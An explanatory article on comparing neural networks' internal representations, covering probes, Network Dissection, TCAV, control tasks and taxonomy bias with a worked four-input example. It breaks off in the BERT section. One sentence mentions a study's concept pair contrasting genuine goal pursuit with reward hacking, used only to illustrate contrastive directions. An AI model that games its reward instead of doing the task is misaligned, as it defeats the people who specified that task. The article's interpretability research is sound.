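# Comparing representations across neural networks: predefined concepts or learned features

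## What it means to compare two networks' representations

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another list, called its activations. Two networks can give the same answers even when their activations are very different. Researchers who study representations compare these activations to find out how similar two networks are internally. Such comparisons help them see what changes when a network gets wider or deeper, how supervised and unsupervised training differ, and whether a small network trained to copy a large one resembles it internally as well as in its answers.

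There are at least three ways to compare two networks' representations, and all of them start from a table of activations. One is to choose concepts in advance, such as "dog" or "deception", and look for each of them in both networks. Another is to let an algorithm extract recurring structure from the activations and then measure how much of it the networks share. A third is to compute a single score for how similar two layers are, without using any concepts.

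### Activations, layers and the matrix X

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, describes a network as a composition of functions, one per layer. A three-layer network is f₃ ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ acts on the input and each later function acts on the previous one's output. To get a layer's representation, one runs n inputs through the network up to that layer and records the activations. If the layer has p neurons, the result is a matrix X with n rows and p columns, where each row holds the layer's activations for one input and each column holds one neuron's activations across all the inputs.

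The second network receives the same inputs, called the input set, in the same order and produces a matrix Y. Row 7 of X and row 7 of Y therefore come from the same photograph. This pairing of rows is the only correspondence between the two networks that is known without further analysis.

Researchers sometimes have to decide what counts as a row. Some image networks produce a grid of activations for each picture, which the researcher may flatten into one long row. A language model produces a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) average the token vectors within each short synthetic story, leaving out the first fifty tokens.

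Outputs are much easier to compare than activations. If both networks sort pictures into the same classes, the third output number stands for the same class in both, such as "cat". The third neuron of a hidden layer has no such shared meaning. If the networks' outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But Klabunde and colleagues stress that two networks that behave alike may use dissimilar representations.

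### Why the coordinates do not line up

The most obvious obstacle is that the two layers can have different widths. If one has 500 neurons and the other has 2,000, we cannot subtract Y from X. Even when the widths are equal, the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. If the same architecture is trained twice from different random starting weights, there is no reason to expect neuron 12 in one run to do the same job as neuron 12 in the other.

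Reordering the neurons would not always cure this, since a network can also spread the same content over its neurons in a different mixture. Suppose that the next layer begins by multiplying X by a weight matrix W. Now rotate the representation: replace X by X′ = XQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, one that satisfies QQᵀ = I and so leaves all lengths and angles as they were. Replace the weights by W′ = QᵀW. Then

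X′W′ = XQQᵀW = XW.

If we multiply a layer's representation X by an invertible matrix M and replace the next layer's weights W with M⁻¹W, the next layer computes exactly what it did before, even though every number in the representation may have changed. This is true whether or not M is a rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) make this argument for layers of different widths in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, then dispute how much should follow from it.

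*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates a language model's hidden state to make it easier to store the model's numbers in 4 bits each, which is hard when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. The method folds the inverse rotation into the neighbouring weights, so the rotation itself does not change the full-precision model's output. In the tenth layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the rotation removed the outlying coordinates. Comparing the original and rotated models coordinate by coordinate would therefore show large differences, even though both compute the same function.

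Applying the rotation before or after this model's normalisation step, RMSNorm, gives the same result, because RMSNorm divides each vector by its length and a rotation does not change length. LayerNorm, an alternative, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so applying an arbitrary rotation before LayerNorm does not generally give the same result as applying it after.

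The axes do matter in the many layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, for instance by setting negative values to zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. It counts the neurons of image networks and the inner layers of a transformer's feed-forward blocks as privileged, but not word embeddings or the transformer's residual stream (the running sum to which each block adds its output). In a privileged basis it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to, but the neuron with the same number in another network need not respond to the same thing.

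Rotations also arise between independently trained networks. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) reports that image networks of one architecture, trained separately on the same data, align well after an orthogonal transformation. One could therefore rotate the second of two such networks onto the first and then compare coordinates. But the finding covers only a single architecture and a single set of data, and a rotation would not be enough to align networks related by a more general invertible map, which changes the angles and distances between inputs.

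Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured that damage in two small networks. He inserted an invertible map after a hidden layer and undid it in the classifier, so that every prediction stayed the same. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between pairs of inputs (the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors) changed by 0.13 on average. He also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The inputs on both lists made up 72 per cent of those on either, so roughly eight in ten neighbours stayed the same. In a small image network, cosine similarity changed less, by 0.05, and the overlap was about the same. The amounts depend on the maps he chose, so they are little guide to how far two separately trained networks would differ. They do show that two versions of a network can make identical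 predictions even when a pair of inputs is close together in only one of them.

### Concepts chosen in advance and features learned from activations

If the networks' coordinates are unsuitable for comparison, we need other units, and concepts are the obvious candidates. A predefined concept is a property that people choose and label before they examine the networks. The concept vocabulary is the full list of concepts used in a comparison, along with any taxonomy that organises it. A learned feature is a direction or unit that an algorithm extracts from the activations without concept labels. Someone may name it later after looking at the inputs that activate it most.

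*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) distinguishes "closed-world" work, in which a labelled dataset defines the concepts of interest, from "open-world" work, in which the method has to discover them. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, applies the same distinction to comparing several networks. It describes closed-world work as evaluating whether predefined concepts exist in a network's neurons or layer activations, and open-world methods as not assuming that the set of concepts is known beforehand. Open-world methods can find concepts that a predefined list would probably omit. For example, Kowal and colleagues clustered an image classifier's activations on pictures of tow trucks and found, in a middle layer, a concept they describe as a wheel on the road, built from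 the separate concepts of wheels and asphalt in the layer before.

The usual closed-world tool is the probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a predefined concept from activations. If a probe can tell animals from vehicles using only the rows of X, that layer encodes the distinction in a form the probe can use. Scherbakov and colleagues apply a particularly simple variant to 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts in 148 classes. For each pair, a language model wrote matched stories, and the difference between the average activations for the two sides gives one direction in the network under study. They did this for six models from three families. They call the results "feature vectors", but in the terms used here these are directions for predefined concepts, since people specified each contrast first. One pair contrasts genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, meaning exploiting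 the reward system without doing the task. The researchers treat the pair as the unit because the same concept can yield a different direction when paired with a different opposite. Choosing a vocabulary therefore includes choosing what to contrast each concept with.

Learned features usually come from a dictionary. This is a matrix D whose rows are feature directions, together with a matrix Z that holds each feature's strength on each input, such that

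X ≈ ZD.

Each row of activations is then approximately a weighted sum of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to find such a decomposition using few features per input. In the version that Thasarathan and colleagues use, an encoder computes a strength for every feature, keeps the K largest for each input and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then multiplies the resulting strengths, Z, by D. Training reduces the difference between X and ZD. It uses no concept labels, although researchers have to choose K and the number of features.

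The dictionary normally has more features than the layer has neurons because of superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this term for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sharing dimensions this way causes interference, meaning that reading along one direction picks up a little of its neighbours. Superposition can also make a linear probe miss what another reader of the same activations would find. Shi and colleagues work through an example with two rarely active features stored in a single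 dimension. A simple nonlinear reader recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, but the best linear reader leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) shows that both settings can represent concepts as directions, with a strength for each input. They differ in how they choose the directions in D. Closed-world methods use human labels, while a sparse autoencoder chooses directions by how accurately and sparsely they rebuild the activations. Rocchi and colleagues see weaknesses in both approaches, because a predefined taxonomy may be incomplete or fit badly with what the network learned, and many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well.

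### Four inputs and two small networks

A small example with four inputs illustrates the difficulty. There is one input for each combination of kind (k = +1 for an animal, k = −1 for a vehicle) and colour (c = +1 for red, c = −1 for blue). Network A represents each input as (2k, c), and network B represents it as (k, 2c).

| Input | k | c | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red animal | +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
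| Blue animal | +1 | −1 | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Red vehicle | −1 | +1 | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Blue vehicle | −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

Halving the first number in A's representation and doubling the second gives B's representation. This is the same as multiplying A's representation by a diagonal matrix with entries ½ and 2. That matrix is invertible, so the two representations hold the same information, and a linear layer with adjusted weights can compute from B anything that a linear layer can compute from A. For example, kind is half the first number in A and the whole first number in B.

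The two networks arrange the inputs differently. In A, the red animal is at distance 2 from the blue animal and distance 4 from the red vehicle. In B the distances are swapped, so the red animal's nearest neighbour is the blue animal in A and the red vehicle in B. Kind (animal or vehicle) accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in A and 20 per cent in B. A comparison has to match each input in A with the same input in B, and no rotation can do this. A quarter turn lays A's rectangle of points exactly over B's, but it puts A's blue animal where B has its red animal.

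Whether A and B are similar depends on whether scale matters. Cain recommends using only quantities that stay the same under every invertible map, or else stating which coordinates to use. One choice he discusses is whitening, which rescales a representation until it has the same variance in every direction. Whitening turns both networks' representations into (k, c), so the difference disappears. Kornblith and colleagues object to discarding scale because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is sensitive to it. A linear layer trained on A would learn to use kind before colour, and one trained on B would learn to use colour first. They also observe that the same directions vary most in image networks trained from different random starts, which would be odd if scale were an accident of the coordinates. On their view, the emphasis on kind or colour is part of what a network has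 learned.

The disagreement depends on the reference, meaning whatever the two networks have to resemble each other in. Measuring A and B more carefully cannot settle it, since every number in them is already known. Researchers can use named concepts as the reference and score kind and colour separately in each network. They can also compare the whole space, using a single similarity measure such as CKA or RSA to see how similarly the two networks arrange the same inputs, which requires no named concepts. The third option is to use learned features. Researchers either extract these from each network and match them, or train a joint dictionary on both networks at once, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does for language models of different architectures.

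## Comparing networks by concepts chosen in advance

To compare two networks by named concepts, researchers score each concept in each network and then compare the scores. They don't need to match one network's neurons with the other's, because the labels belong to the inputs, which both networks share. "Animal" therefore means the same thing in both networks, even if their layers differ in width.

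### The linear probe

The simplest way to score a concept is to train a linear probe. Researchers label every input, for example as "animal" or "vehicle", and set aside some rows of the representation X. They use the remaining rows to fit a weight vector w and a constant b, so that x · w + b is positive when the row x comes from an animal and negative when it comes from a vehicle. The score is the share of held-out rows that the probe classifies correctly. Testing on held-out rows matters because a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when a layer has more neurons than there are training inputs.

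A probe for a concept with more than two values has one weight vector per value. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained such probes to assign 45 part-of-speech tags to words. They also tried multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small networks with their own hidden layers and can detect a concept even when no flat boundary separates its values.

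In the four-input example, suppose we train a probe for kind on the two red inputs and test it on the two blue ones. In both A and B, the boundary halfway between the red animal and the red vehicle depends only on the first number, so the probe classifies both blue inputs correctly. A probe for colour trained on the animals and tested on the vehicles also scores 100 per cent on both networks.

A and B don't necessarily represent kind in the same way. The animals and vehicles are 4 apart in A but only 2 apart in B. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every number without moving the boundary, the probe for kind is right about 98 per cent of the time on A and 84 per cent on B. We can also turn A's boundary by up to 63 degrees before it misclassifies one of the original inputs, but B's by only 27 degrees.

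| Score | Kind in A | Kind in B | Colour in A | Colour in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance between the two groups | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Probe accuracy with added noise | 98% | 84% | 84% | 98% |
| Turn of the boundary before an error | 63° | 27° | 27° | 63° |

Perfect probe accuracy only means that some direction separates the two groups. It doesn't show how far apart the groups are or whether later layers use that direction. The probe may even be detecting a different property. If most of the red inputs were vehicles, for example, a probe for kind could do well by detecting colour.

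### Matching single neurons to labelled images

A probe can combine all the neurons in a layer. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead tested whether single units of image networks matched named concepts. They compiled Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled most concepts pixel by pixel. The labels cover 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours.

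Each unit in a convolutional network produces a small map for every image, with one activation per location. Bau and colleagues found the level that only 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations exceeded, enlarged the map to the size of the image and marked the region above that level. They then compared the marked region M with the region L that carried a concept's label, summing over the images:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.

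This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the ratio exceeded 0.04, a low threshold. If the two regions have the same total area, an overlap of about 8 per cent of that area is enough.

"Network Dissection" summarised each layer by the number of different concepts for which it had a detector. Among four architectures, ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise places had more than networks trained to recognise objects. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and one trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors.

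Bau and colleagues also randomly rotated the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Such a rotation need not change the network's output, but the number of detected concepts fell by 80 per cent. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have very different Network Dissection scores. A linear probe would be unaffected, since its weights can rotate along with the activations. It tests whether a concept is available anywhere in the layer, whereas Network Dissection tests whether the concept lines up with one neuron.

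*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) casts doubt on these matches. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues show overlap by at most 30 per cent, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The paper also notes that a match does not establish what the unit does in the network, since nobody removed the unit to see what changed.

### Concept activation vectors

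Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, studied whether a concept affects a network's answer, for instance whether stripes matter when it classifies a picture as a zebra. They collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, and trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets at one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

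The next step is to ask how the network's score for "zebra" changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. If f(x) is the layer's activation for picture x, and h is the function that computes the zebra score from it, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

A positive S(x) means that adding a little "striped" raises the zebra score. The final score, TCAV ("testing with CAVs"), is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures. They discard a concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

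The researchers tested TCAV on four networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in captioned pictures. The networks differed in how often the captions were wrong during training. To find out which networks relied on the pictures, the researchers removed the captions and measured accuracy. For cucumbers, both this accuracy and the TCAV score of the image concept rose as the training captions became less reliable, so the score tracked how much the networks relied on the pictures.

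TCAV uses only the sign of the sensitivity, which helps when networks differ in scale. Suppose that linear output layers in A and B both compute k as the score for "animal". Moving one unit in the direction of kind raises that score by ½ in A and by 1 in B. B looks twice as sensitive only because its values for kind are half as large. The TCAV score is 1 in both networks because the sensitivity is positive in both.

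Relying on the sign also makes the score unstable. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that when a concept has almost no influence, small errors in the vector flip the sign, and collecting more examples may not help. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function of S(x), so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. The score also depends on how researchers compute the vector. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that the widely used vectors from support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, can give arbitrary TCAV scores. In one controlled test on pictures of birds, noise in such a vector made the concept "wing" seem to count against the correct class. Computing the vector by subtracting the average activation of the non-concept examples from that of the concept examples gave the correct sign.

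Researchers were still using and revising these methods in 2025 and 2026. *E-TCAV* (2026) keeps the significance test but uses 30 runs per concept by default. Scherbakov and colleagues used average-difference vectors on language models. Linear probes are still widely used on language models, now usually with the controls described below.

### From concept scores to a comparison of networks

A network's profile is its list of scores, one per concept. Researchers can compare two profiles concept by concept, correlate them, or reduce each to a single figure, as Bau and colleagues did by counting detectors. The count leaves out the most useful information, which is what concepts each network detects. Two networks with fifty detectors each might have no detected concepts in common. The comparison also depends on the kind of score, since A and B have identical profiles if we use probe accuracy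 and opposite ones if we use distance.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, built such profiles for more than seventy pretrained image networks, using concepts derived from human judgements. The judgements came from an earlier project, in which 5,301 people looked at pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, three at a time, and picked the odd one out 1.46 million times. People disagree on some triplets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. The earlier researchers estimated from repeated answers that no method could match more than about 67 per cent of the choices, compared with a third for guessing.

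Muttenthaler and colleagues found the two pictures in each triplet whose activations had the highest cosine similarity and took the third as the network's odd one out. They call the share of human answers that these choices match "zero-shot accuracy", because the method requires no further training. One triplet in the four-input example is the red animal, the blue animal and the red vehicle. In A the two animals are the most similar pair, with a cosine of 0.6, so the odd one out is the vehicle. In B the two red inputs are the most similar pair, so it is the blue animal. If people sort by kind, A matches them on all four possible triplets and B on none, even though a probe for kind has perfect accuracy on both.

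Zero-shot accuracy was almost unrelated (r = 0.099) to how well a network classified images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Architecture and size also made little difference, but the training objective did matter. A ResNet-50 matched 52.8 per cent of human answers when trained with one variant of the usual classification loss and 45.8 per cent when trained with another.

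To measure accuracy on separate concepts, the researchers used VICE, a statistical model fitted to the human answers. It describes each object by its strength on 45 dimensions, such as being an animal, being a vehicle or being related to sport. People therefore supplied the concepts through their choices rather than by listing them. The researchers kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They assigned each triplet to the dimension on which its two most similar objects had the highest combined strength, then computed every network's accuracy on each of the 45 sets.

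Networks represented food and animals well but sport and royal objects badly, especially those trained only on ImageNet. No type of network was best on every concept. Networks trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, did well on an animal dimension but were among the worst on vehicles, where some ResNets did best. The best ImageNet network also beat ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on about three billion labelled images, on tools, technology, paper and liquids.

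The researchers then learned a linear transformation for each network, replacing every activation vector x with Wx. They chose the matrix W to make the human answers as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The test triplets contained none of the objects used in training. Agreement with the human answers rose from 46.7 to 60.6 per cent for CLIP's ViT-L/14 version, and from 50.9 to 56.0 for a standard ResNet-50. All the image-text networks and ViT-G/14 ended between about 60 and 61.5 per cent, compared with 64 for VICE. The transformations also improved agreement with two other sets of human judgements, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, so the improvement was not limited to the odd-one-out task.

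The transformation also made the profiles more uniform. The image-text networks and ViT-G/14 now led on almost every concept, with exceptions such as outdoor and powdery things, and their lead was largest for sport and royal objects. AlexNet and the EfficientNets came last. In a separate test, the researchers used linear regression to predict each VICE dimension directly from the activations. For most networks, the regression explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in the dimensions that matter most to human choices, and generally less in the others.

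The right ranking depends on the purpose. Zero-shot accuracy measures which concepts dominate the network's own arrangement of the pictures, whereas accuracy after the transformation measures what a linear readout could recover from it. A suitable W would stretch B's differences in kind until they outweighed its differences in colour, and B would then match people as well as A does. Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared the networks with each other and found that pairs that chose the same odd one out tended to have high centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores.

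*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares several families of language models on a much shorter list of two concepts per word. The first is the lexeme, or dictionary form, which is "walk" for both "walks" and "walked". The second is the inflection, such as past tense or plural. The researchers trained linear and MLP probes at each layer. In every family of English models, the linear probes' accuracy for the lexeme began between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth, while their accuracy for inflection stayed near 0.9 to 1.0 at all layers. In Turkish, averaged over the models, lexeme accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25, while in Russian and Chinese it remained at 0.6 to 0.8 in the later layers.

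The shared decline is good evidence that these models treat word identity similarly as depth increases. The inflection result is weaker evidence, because scores this close to the maximum have little room to differ between models. The models could encode inflection along directions of very different strength, as A and B do with kind, and still get the same score.

### When the probe learns the concept itself

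The usual objection to probes is that a high score may reflect the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in the input. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a part-of-speech probe might memorise that "walk" is a verb. It would then need only the word's identity from the network, not any knowledge of grammar.

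Hewitt and Liang addressed this with a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags were random, the probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and tested this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

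| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP is nearly as accurate when it has to memorise random tags. Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two representations. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. The same could happen between two networks, so a small difference in accuracy is not enough to rank them.

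*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give a word like "love" a single tag, although it can be a noun or a verb, which makes the control unrealistically simple and rewards pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that prompts the language model for the label reached 74 per cent on the control task. This would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether the probe alone accounts for success on random labels.

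Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a standard check, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports values of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection. Researchers also adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one. The average margin was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

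Another reply is to measure how hard the concept is to extract. Suppose we send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message must describe the probe and then correct its mistakes, and its total length in bits is the description length. A complicated probe that memorises the labels takes many bits to describe, so it shortens the message little. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) argues that this measure removes the need to tune the probe's size, as Hewitt and Liang had to. Description length could also distinguish A from B. The boundary for kind can be off by 63 degrees in A but only 27 in B, so the probe's weights can be described less precisely, and in fewer bits, for A.

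### Removing a concept

To establish that a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the representation and observe the output, because neither selectivity nor description length can show this. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, did this with five image networks, using synthetic pictures that combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge. The eight possible properties formed 18 classes. They trained linear probes to find each property, then removed the direction that best separated it from its alternatives. If a network classifies pictures by their layout, removing the layout should reduce its accuracy to chance on the classes that depend on it, without changing its accuracy on the others.

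The networks passed two tests: probes found the same property across different classes, and removing one property left the others intact. They failed the causal test. This may reflect the method as much as the networks, because the researchers removed only one direction per property, and the method cannot remove information that a linear probe cannot read. Still, finding a concept in several networks with a probe does not show that the concept drives their answers. The test would also miss some differences in how networks represent a concept. For example, deleting the first number removes all information about kind from both A and B.

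### Where named concepts work well

When concepts are chosen in advance, researchers can state a hypothesis before they look at the networks and then test it. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. They found that it gave weight to a type of aneurysm when diagnosing mild cases, although doctors associate that sign with more severe ones. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the sign less weight, and she could describe this correction because the concept already had a name. Such tests can also need little data. In one, 30 pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered when a network classified images as dumbbells.

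Other researchers can repeat the test on a new network, whatever its architecture, with the same inputs and labels, so each result is about the same concept. Named concepts are therefore well suited to questions such as whether a smaller network has kept a particular distinction that a larger one makes, but less suited to finding out what else the two networks represent. As *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) acknowledges, a unit that matches a concept missing from the vocabulary gets a low score, even if people would recognise the concept at once.

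## Whether a fixed vocabulary imposes its hierarchy

Even a complete vocabulary can distort a comparison, because people also arrange the concepts in it. They put "dog" under "animal", for example, and linguists usually consider it simpler to tag a word as a noun than to work out whom "she" refers to. If researchers score two networks against such an arrangement, part of the result may reflect the arrangement rather than the networks.

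This could mislead researchers in two ways. They might find an order among concepts, such as general to specific or simple to complex, only because they arranged the concepts in that order. They might also rank networks by how closely each one matches the human scheme, then mistake this for a ranking of how much structure each network has. Both worries rest on the same argument:

1. A concept vocabulary comes with an organisation.
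2. The scores inherit that organisation through the choice of levels, the number of concepts in each branch and the templates that define each category.
3. Networks need not share it.
4. A comparison may therefore report the vocabulary's structure as the networks' own.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but how much it matters depends on the method and on the networks.

### One pair of networks, several templates

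The four-input example shows how a scheme can determine a result. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is one way to compare a network with a scheme. Researchers list the distance between each pair of inputs in the network, then correlate that list with a template, which lists the distances the scheme assigns to the same pairs. A template for kind might assign a distance of 0 to two inputs of the same kind and 1 to an animal and a vehicle.

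| Pair | Squared distance in A | Squared distance in B | Kind template | Colour template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red animal, blue animal | 4 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Red vehicle, blue vehicle | 4 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Red animal, red vehicle | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue animal, blue vehicle | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red animal, blue vehicle | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue animal, red vehicle | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The kind template correlates at 0.97 with A and −0.28 with B, so A looks well organised and B does not. The colour template reverses the two values. The networks are the same in both cases, so the ranking comes from the template.

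A linear probe for kind is perfectly accurate on B, so B contains information about kind despite its negative score. The score is negative because any two inputs of the same kind in this set differ in colour, and B places different colours far apart.

Suppose we turn the template into a taxonomy with kind at the top and colour below it. The path from the red animal to the blue animal then has two steps, and the path from either animal to a vehicle has four. The correlations are still 0.97 and −0.28, because these path lengths only rescale the template's original values of 0 and 1. Putting colour at the top swaps the two networks' correlations. A template that counts both properties equally, with 1 for pairs that differ in one property and 2 for pairs that differ in both, has a correlation of 0.69 with each network.

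The number of concepts in each branch can have a similar effect. Suppose we score each concept by the share of variance it accounts for, then average over the vocabulary. With one concept for kind and one for colour, both networks average 50 per cent. If the vocabulary is instead "animal", "vehicle", "living thing", "machine" and "red", A averages 68 per cent and B 32, because four of the five concepts divide the inputs by kind. A real example is the collection used in Network Dissection, which labels over fifty times as many objects as colours, so detecting every colour would add little to a network's count of detected concepts.

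### Where the hierarchy enters

Many comparisons take their hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English that links each noun to more general ones. *CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that uses WordNet to compare the neurons of two image networks. CLIP, an image-text network, estimates which concepts appear in each picture, and the tool matches these estimates with each neuron's activations. Li and colleagues also add the more general term for each concept if it is missing, and repeat this until they reach "entity". The tool then shows what fraction of each network's neurons corresponds to each concept.

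A hierarchy helps because few people could survey thousands of individual concepts, but it can also split up neurons that respond to similar scenes. One comparison used a network trained on pictures of artificial objects and another trained on pictures of natural ones. A separate plot of individual neurons revealed a group in both networks that responded to underwater scenes. In the first network, these neurons matched concepts such as snorkels and oxygen masks, and in the second they matched anemone fish and sea slugs. A hierarchy that divides equipment from animals puts these neurons in distant branches.

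In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues extract a taxonomy from a network without needing a human one, then compare the result with WordNet. They correlate the activations of every pair of neurons, including the output neurons for the classes, and use the stronger correlations to give each neuron a vector. A clustering algorithm then merges the closest vectors step by step into a tree.

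WordNet enters when they name the clusters. For a cluster C and a category t, they calculate

F(C, t) = 2n / (N_C + N_t),

where n is the number of members of t in the cluster, N_C is the size of the cluster and N_t is the size of the category. They use these scores to assign categories to clusters and delete any cluster left without one. A grouping that the network makes but WordNet doesn't name can therefore disappear before the comparison begins. The final score, which they call semantic adequacy, measures how closely the remaining tree matches WordNet.

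The best scores came from ResNets with extra branches trained to predict broader groups as well as individual classes. This is unsurprising, since the score is higher for networks that are closer to a human taxonomy. Horta and colleagues justify the score by arguing that people can interpret such a network in familiar terms, which is a reasonable goal. But a network that organised the classes just as richly in a different way would score badly.

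Researchers who want a hierarchy also have to choose one. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, rejected WordNet because its relations are often unintuitive, and wrote their own list of ten domains. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet but had to turn it into a tree, since a noun can have several more general terms. For each word, they kept only the one that placed the word deepest in the tree.

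Averaging also involves a choice of weights. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) gives every level of a hierarchy equal weight. Before filtering, the location data contain 27,971 places at the lowest level and only 22 regions two levels above, so a single region affects the average far more than a single place does.

The first premise is therefore true of these methods but too strong as a general claim. Researchers who probe a plain list of concepts and report each score separately impose no hierarchy, although the selection and proportions of the concepts still matter. They impose one only when they group the scores, draw a template or arrange the concepts in an expected order.

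### The BERT pipeline

The best-known dispute about an expected order concerns BERT, a language model released in 2018. Older language software often worked as a pipeline that tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out its meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow a similar order. They chose eight labelling tasks, most of them steps in the pipeline, and froze BERT's weights so that training the probes would not change them.

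For each task they trained a series of probes. The probe for layer l could use that layer and all the layers before it, so any improvement on the previous probe measures what layer l adds:

Δ(l) = Score(l) − Score(l − 1).

They summarised the gains as an expected layer, which is the average layer number weighted by the gain:

expected layer = Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l).

For example, if a score rises by 10 points at layer 2 and by 5 points at layer 8, the expected layer is (2 × 10 + 8 × 5) / 15 = 4.

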